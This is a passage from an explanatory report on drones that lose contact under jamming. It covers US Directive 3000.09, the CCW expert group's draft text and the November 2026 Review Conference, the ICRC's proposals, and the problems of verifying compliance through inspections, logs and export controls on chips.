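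Keeping a person in contact can also make it too easy to blame that person. Bode and Watts found that officials often attribute air defence disasters to "human error" when the system's design, the training and the time available gave the operator little chance of getting it right. A drone pilot who had 15 seconds to examine a truck a few pixels wide could be blamed in the same way. It would be fair to hold the Kherson pilots responsible because they could see whom they were attacking and had time to stop. A pilot who could do neither should not be blamed in place of the commander who ordered the attack or the company that built the software.

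Armies could make these cases easier to investigate by saving the pilot's video, the software version, the target settings and the crew's reasons for attacking. They can store most of this before the drone reaches the jammer, so jamming does not justify having no record.

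## National rules and treaty talks on weapons that lose contact, 2012 to 2026

The United States has had a written rule for weapons that lose contact since November 2012, when the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Governments have discussed international rules for more than ten years, but by December 2026 they had agreed only to draft an instrument and to decide later whether it would be legally binding.

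### The American rule on lost communications

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must be designed so that, if communications are degraded or lost, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorised person had already selected them.

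The rule therefore lets a drone finish an attack its pilot has begun. The directive also classifies homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in front of the seeker when it starts searching. An FPV drone with terminal guidance easily fits this category because its pilot normally watches the target while locking on.

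The rule still lets the US military build a drone that finds its own targets under jamming. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon, and the directive requires senior officials to approve the development and, later, the fielding of most such weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. An approved weapon still has to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator, so it has to stop if jamming has cut its link to the operator.

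The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the rule on lost communications. The revision exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode designed to work autonomously, so adding an autonomous search mode to a piloted drone would trigger the review even if crews seldom used it. The directive does not appear to have been revised since, and Lundgren and Wood still quoted the department's definition in 2026. But the directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

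### What Ukraine and Russia have promised

Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify the target, and officially its forces do not field weapons that select and engage targets on their own. A pilot who examines a truck before locking on meets this requirement. The drone that Ukraine reportedly tested in Crimea could not have met it that way. Ukraine could argue that people verified the area beforehand, but it has not publicly explained how the tests fit its policy.

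Russia also says it supports human control. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law of war. The delegate added that the forms and methods of control should be "left up to states to decide", that Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and that it expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm.

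This position would let Russia argue that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was under human control, because people had programmed it to fly to a petrol station. Other governments could still object that a petrol station in a city was an unlawful target. But if each state may define control for itself, they would find it harder to object that the drone had no antenna.

### The text that the UN experts agreed

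The UN Group of Governmental Experts works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Between 2024 and 2026, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings on a draft. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the agreed text was not yet public when the Netherlands announced it in September.

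The most detailed draft in circulation at the start of 2026 was the GGE on LAWS text dated 18 December 2025, which combined prohibitions with looser measures. It prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also listed what states "should" do to ensure human judgement and control. They should limit target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, and restrict it to military objects. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.

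A jammed weapon can't receive new parameters, so under this draft it would have to keep the old ones. It could fly around an obstacle but not add fuel tankers to a target list of tanks. But the draft set no maximum time or area, so armies could claim to have limited a drone whether they let it search a 200-metre square for five minutes or a whole district for an hour.

The draft accepted self-deactivation in place of an order to stop, so even a Molniya without an antenna could comply if it had a timer. But the timer would prevent an attack only if it ran out before the drone found a target.

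Negotiators changed the text considerably in 2026. In January, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the December draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The July version restored the requirement, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Unlike some earlier drafts, however, that version did not limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships.

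More text was cut in the final week. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records In den Bosch explaining on 3 September why a paragraph about making and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons had been removed. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations.

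The wording on human control also changed. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercised the control. The new word order could otherwise have suggested that software might do so. The December draft therefore shows what governments were discussing, but not the exact wording they adopted.

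Human Rights Watch objected more fundamentally that the draft required states to keep control but did not explicitly prohibit weapons that inherently lack it. Türkiye wanted weaker obligations than the draft's. According to a United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate stated several reservations before the report was adopted. Türkiye did not read the references to control as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase, or as creating a standard beyond the existing law of war. It also held that a weapon could act autonomously within parameters a human had authorised earlier, including to protect itself.

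Scharre's "fail-dangerous" rule allowed limited force in self-defence when contact was lost. A drone following it might attack an air-defence crew that no operator had selected. Türkiye reads the UN text as not preventing this if a commander authorised it before launch.

### Where terminal guidance falls

The chair interprets the UN characterisation as depending on what a weapon can do and on whether people or software determine the particular target. Applying this interpretation to jammed drones gives the following results.

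| What the drone does after contact ends | Is it an autonomous weapon under the UN characterisation? |
|---|---|
| Follows the truck its pilot marked | Probably not |
| Finds a particular fuel tank from a picture planners loaded | Probably not |
| Attacks a truck in a convoy that planners identified | Probably not |
| Loses its lock and switches to a similar car | Unclear |
| Attacks any military truck it finds in an area | Yes |
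| Follows a marked truck, but also has a working search mode | Yes, because of the search mode |

Ordinary terminal guidance therefore probably falls outside the characterisation. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) connects this boundary to the duty to verify a target. A pilot can verify the target before locking on, but nobody can do so at launch if software will choose the object later.

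A lock can also leave part of the choice to software. If a pilot marks a distant point near two cars, the software may select which one to follow. If smoke hides a truck, the tracker may later pick up a different one. The army may call this a tracking error, but it makes little difference to someone in the second truck whether a programmer intended the software to choose.

The convoy case is also unclear. Suppose planners identify five military trucks travelling together, and the drone arrives ten minutes after losing contact. By then the trucks may be mixed with civilian traffic, and the drone has to distinguish them from other vehicles. If it can recognise only trucks in general, it is choosing from a class of targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon on the chair's reading.

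Some weapons can change between autonomous and non-autonomous when a crew changes a setting. Aurel Sari's article for the Lieber Institute describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon that learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike and compares them with what its seeker detects. Users decide whether it may attack a secondary target. Under a rule based on how an army uses the weapon, its classification would depend on this setting, but a rule based on capability would count it as autonomous even with the function switched off.

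"Capable" is unclear for drones. It could refer to the software installed on the day of the attack or to what the same computer could do after an update. The narrower meaning would let an army keep a search program on a laptop and install it an hour before launch. The broader one might cover nearly every drone with a good camera and a fast enough computer, including many that crews use only for terminal guidance. The American directive avoids some of this difficulty because its test is whether a weapon has a mode designed for autonomous operation. But the UN group considered and did not adopt proposals based on a system's intended purpose.

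Sari also objects to the phrase "identify, select, and engage". The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Sari would drop it again, because an army could otherwise give a person a nominal part in identification and claim that the whole system was no longer autonomous. For example, an operator might approve "vehicles" as a category shortly before the link failed, but the drone would still choose which vehicle to attack.

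Another dispute concerns who must make the legal assessment. The draft required "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment, allowing software to do some of the work, or that a person must make every legal judgement. Sari argues that under the second reading, no weapon that selects its own target after launch could lawfully be used, because nobody can judge a particular object before knowing what it is. That would amount to a ban, which the governments drafting the text did not intend. The disagreement affects onboard target selection much more than terminal guidance, since a pilot can judge a truck before locking onto it.

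### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, leaving the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, to decide the next step. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate from the draft text by 4 September, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the convention, a small majority of its 128 members. Automated Decision Research belongs to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, so it has an interest in showing that support is growing, but it lists the states and their statements.

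The governments that spoke most often were more divided. Automated Decision Research found that 26 states spoke at least five times during the March session. Thirteen of them supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not, and five had taken no position.

At the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher count. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Automated Decision Research counts 130 because it includes any state that has expressed general support since the group began monitoring. The figures are compatible, but a government that once supported a treaty in principle may not be ready to negotiate one now.

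The conference required consensus, so 98 supporters were not enough, and it ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Governments will then decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The United States opposed a treaty mandate and favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

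Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the Swiss announcement alongside a news report in which campaigners call the result disappointing. Stop Killer Robots considered the mandate diluted and warned that it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

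Switzerland has a point, because the group's previous task was to formulate "elements" and its new task is to draft an instrument. But the two governments whose opposition Jurist emphasises can still block a binding result in 2028. Even if they accept a protocol, it will apply only to states that join it.

Supporters could negotiate in another forum where no single state has a veto. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States or Russia. Russia says that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. A treaty without the main military powers could still influence manufacturers and allies, but it can weaken when its members feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban, citing the danger from Russia.

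### What the Red Cross proposal would change

The ICRC supports using the agreed text as a basis for negotiations, but wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and restore the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

The ban on targeting people would cover a drone that attacks a soldier it has recognised by itself. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, since soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. If the link were jammed, nobody could tell the drone that a soldier had raised their hands. The ban would not cover a drone whose pilot locks its terminal guidance onto a soldier, although that drone couldn't recognise a surrender in the last seconds either.

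The limit to military objectives by nature would have a larger effect on the drones now being developed. It would allow attacks on tanks, which are military wherever they are. It would exclude civilian buses, and many pickups and fuel tankers, because they become targets only while soldiers are using them and may have returned to civilian use before the drone arrives. It would also exclude petrol pumps and propane tanks, which Russia's autonomous Molniyas reportedly attacked.

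Armies would therefore lose some of the targets for which autonomy is most attractive under jamming, namely supply vehicles moving far behind the front, unless a human could choose the target through a working link. This restriction would be meaningful, which helps explain why agreement is difficult. It would also depend on software that can tell a military truck from a similar civilian one, and neither Ukraine nor Russia has published error rates for that task.

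### How anyone could check

Arms-control inspectors can count missiles or test chemicals, but for an FPV drone they would have to examine the software, because the same camera and computer can be used to follow a truck that an operator has marked or to search for one without an operator. The Zaporizhzhia investigators learned what the drones they examined could recognise because the stored code was unencrypted. An army can encrypt the code if it expects inspections or doesn't want its enemy to copy it.

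Random checks would detect only software that was already installed. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and 1% of them contain a forbidden search mode. Inspectors who examine 50 drones have about a 39% chance of finding at least one with the mode (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If they examine 300, the chance rises to about 95%. But if crews install the mode after the inspectors leave, even an inspection of all 10,000 drones would miss it.

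Inspectors could test whether a drone chooses its own targets when jammed, without needing to see its source code. They could put several dummy vehicles on a range, cut the drone's link before anyone marked one as a target, and see whether it attacked. A drone that turned back or landed would pass. A maker could still cheat by programming the drone to search for targets only in certain places or after a secret command. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran.

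Logs of the software and settings used in each attack could provide information that a test misses, and cryptographic signatures can reveal later changes to the logs. The army would still have to record every flight and give outsiders all the logs. A one-way drone destroys its memory when it explodes, and an army that had attacked civilians would have good reason to get rid of the remaining logs.

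Governments have shown little willingness to give investigators access to a weapon's source code or training data. The December draft asked governments to conduct legal reviews of weapons and to have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents, but it left any exchange of review practices voluntary. Türkiye said the final report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. Without that access, investigators would still depend mainly on captured drones.

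That evidence is useful, but it comes after an attack and usually from the victim's side. A treaty could make it more valuable by giving neutral experts access to wreckage and requiring states to explain what a drone's software was meant to attack. Some cheating is likely without reliable inspections, but a treaty could still be useful because armies that want to obey it would write its limits into their contracts, training and orders.

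### Controlling the chips

Export controls are meant to restrict the hardware instead. Finding and classifying targets takes the most computing power, so cutting off the supply of computers like Nvidia's Jetson Orin would hinder onboard target selection more than basic terminal guidance. But more efficient recognition software could narrow this difference.

The controls have not kept these computer modules out of Russian weapons, because resellers supply them. The modules are small and have many civilian buyers, so exporters have trouble spotting the few that will go into weapons. Markings on captured modules can help investigators trace a batch to a reseller, but another reseller may take over the supply.

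Controls can still make the modules more expensive. Suppose Russia pays $300 for one and better enforcement triples the price to $900. A $1,600 Molniya with a module would then cost $2,500 instead of $1,900, or about a third more. That might reduce the number of drones Russia could afford, but human control would still cost more, at about $7,300 for the same Molniya with a Chinese mesh modem.

Sanctions on modems could reduce the number of long-range drones that Russian operators steer into Ukrainian cities, which is a good reason to impose them. But as a side effect, they also make the link to a human operator scarcer and more expensive, and an autonomous Molniya doesn't need that link. Governments that want to limit both remotely steered and autonomous attacks would have to restrict the computers as well as the modems.
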